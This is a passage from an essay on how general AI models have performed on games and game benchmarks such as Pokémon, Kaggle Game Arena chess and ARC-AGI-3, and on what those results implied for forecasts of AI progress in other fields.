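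| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | Small unfamiliar games without instructions, and no harness built for them | People could solve all of the games | The leading models scored below 1% |
| *Brood War Bench*, September 2026 | Commands in a live match against another model | Estimated from the play | No model was above beginner level |

*Pokémon* suits language models because the game waits for the player. It still takes many hours, and players have to remember where they have been and what they were trying to do. Early in 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using a simpler harness than Gemini's, beat three of the game's eight gym leaders but spent days lost in a cave on a public stream. Gemini's harness gave it much more help by marking explored squares on a map, which makes it much harder to get lost in caves.

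Progress was quick after that. OpenAI's o3 took about 18,000 steps to finish *Pokémon Red*, and GPT-5 took about 6,500 in August 2025. By August 2026, Ajeya Cotra considered AI to have met her milestone of playing such a game as well as a typical ten-year-old. These runs are good evidence that models got better at keeping to a long task, but weaker evidence about their ability to learn a new game, because they had trained on the many *Pokémon* walkthroughs online.

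Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine-learning competitions, started its Game Arena with Google DeepMind. The first event was a chess knockout between eight general models, none of which could consult a chess program. The models had read an enormous amount about chess but played without much skill. A rating of 1200 is roughly that of a casual club player, and specialised software had beaten the world champion 28 years before the event. The organisers added poker and Werewolf, a party game of lying and accusation, in February 2026. By then Google's Gemini 3 models led the chess ratings. The Arena mainly ranks models against each other, so a high place in its table doesn't show how a model compares with people.

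ARC-AGI-3 is the closest of these tests to the "random game" milestone and to Chollet's idea of efficiency. Each game takes place on a grid of coloured squares, and the player has to discover the rules, the controls and even the goal. The designers wrote the games for the test and avoided language and cultural knowledge, so a model can't have read a guide. They score a model on each level by comparing its number of actions with a human's:

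score = (human actions / model actions)²

The maximum score is 100%. If a person needs 20 actions, a model that needs 40 scores 25%, and one that needs 80 scores about 6%. The human figure comes from the second-best first-time player.

Because of this formula, the two headline numbers measure different things. "Humans 100%" means that people could solve every game, while "below 1%" measures efficiency relative to a very good player. An average person would also score well under 100% on that measure. Still, a model that finished most levels using four times as many actions as the human would have scored several per cent, so the models available at launch in March 2026 were failing most levels. Stronger models have come out since.

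The test also shows how much a harness can matter. In one game Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97% with a harness that researchers had designed for games of this kind, but in another game it scored 0% either way. The main leaderboard excludes harnesses made for the test, because otherwise it would partly measure how well the developers understood the games.

The *Brood War* matches add time pressure, which Grok 5 would also face if it played the best human team at League of Legends, as Musk plans.

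These results fit Chollet's argument better than the hope that one system would soon play every game. By 2019, specialised programs had surpassed strong human players at chess, Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2. Six or seven years later, general models with much more knowledge still played some of those games at a beginner's level.

Ngo's pessimism about planning has held up less well. He guessed that if planning required better network designs, these might be decades away. By 2026 general models were writing proofs thousands of lines long. They used the transformer, a network design that was already a year old when he wrote, so planning may not have required a better one.

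### Which abilities came first

By 2023, AI was ahead of experts' 2016 forecasts in writing and coding but behind them in games and robotics, and it has since moved far ahead of them in mathematics. In 2018 it was easy to imagine a different order, with AI progressing from board games to video games, then to robots, and only much later to essays and research mathematics.

People inside the laboratories misjudged the order too. In June 2025, Brockman told Cheeky Pint that he had expected medicine to be among the last fields where AI would be useful. In the same interview, he predicted that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in two to five years. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean community certified as correct, came 17 months later, in November 2026, though a mathematician guided part of the work.

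OpenAI couldn't forecast its own milestones in Dota 2. When the project began, Brockman set dates by which the bot would beat particular players. The first date passed without a win, and he concluded that a team can schedule experiments but not results.

The order partly reflects where the laboratories put their effort. Schneider told Quartz in 2018 that he hoped Dota 2 would be "kind of the last video game milestone". OpenAI retired its program the following year, and DeepMind published no stronger StarCraft player after AlphaStar. Nobody was going to pay for a better Dota 2 bot, but OpenAI began to sell access to its language model GPT-3 in 2020. The first paying customer was AI Dungeon, a text adventure game.

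Data also matters. Language models could learn from the internet's vast record of how people write and program, but there is no comparable record of how hands fold shirts. The Dota 2 program didn't need such a record because it could generate its own experience by playing, and the game's software scored every attempt.

Mathematics and programming now have the same advantage, because a computer can run a program against tests, or check a proof in Lean, as automatically as Dota 2 declares a winner. A model that already succeeds occasionally can therefore practise on them at great scale. In this sense, the Dota 2 win suggested that progress would also be fast outside games, wherever software can score the result. But it did not indicate that models would first have to learn from text, or when that would happen.

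Few people seem to have read it this way at the time. According to PC Gamer, Shivon Zilis, then working with OpenAI, wrote to Musk in April 2018 that the bot's rapid improvement was making staff worry that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought. The email gives no date for AGI, so nobody can score the worry as a forecast. A narrower conclusion, that self-play would soon master other games with a fast simulator and a clear winner, would have been easier to defend and check.

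That year, one of OpenAI's board members judged progress by economic value instead. He told Brockman that if AGI were near, AI should already be producing enormous economic value, and it wasn't. Brockman thought this a fair criticism in 2018 and said in 2025 that this was clearly starting to change. Economic value is slow to appear and hard to attribute to one ability, but it depends on AI being useful outside a simulator. For a single job, a forecaster can test something closer to the work itself. In 2019, for example, timing a robot as it folded twenty unfamiliar shirts would have been a better way to forecast the automation of laundry than any Dota 2 match.
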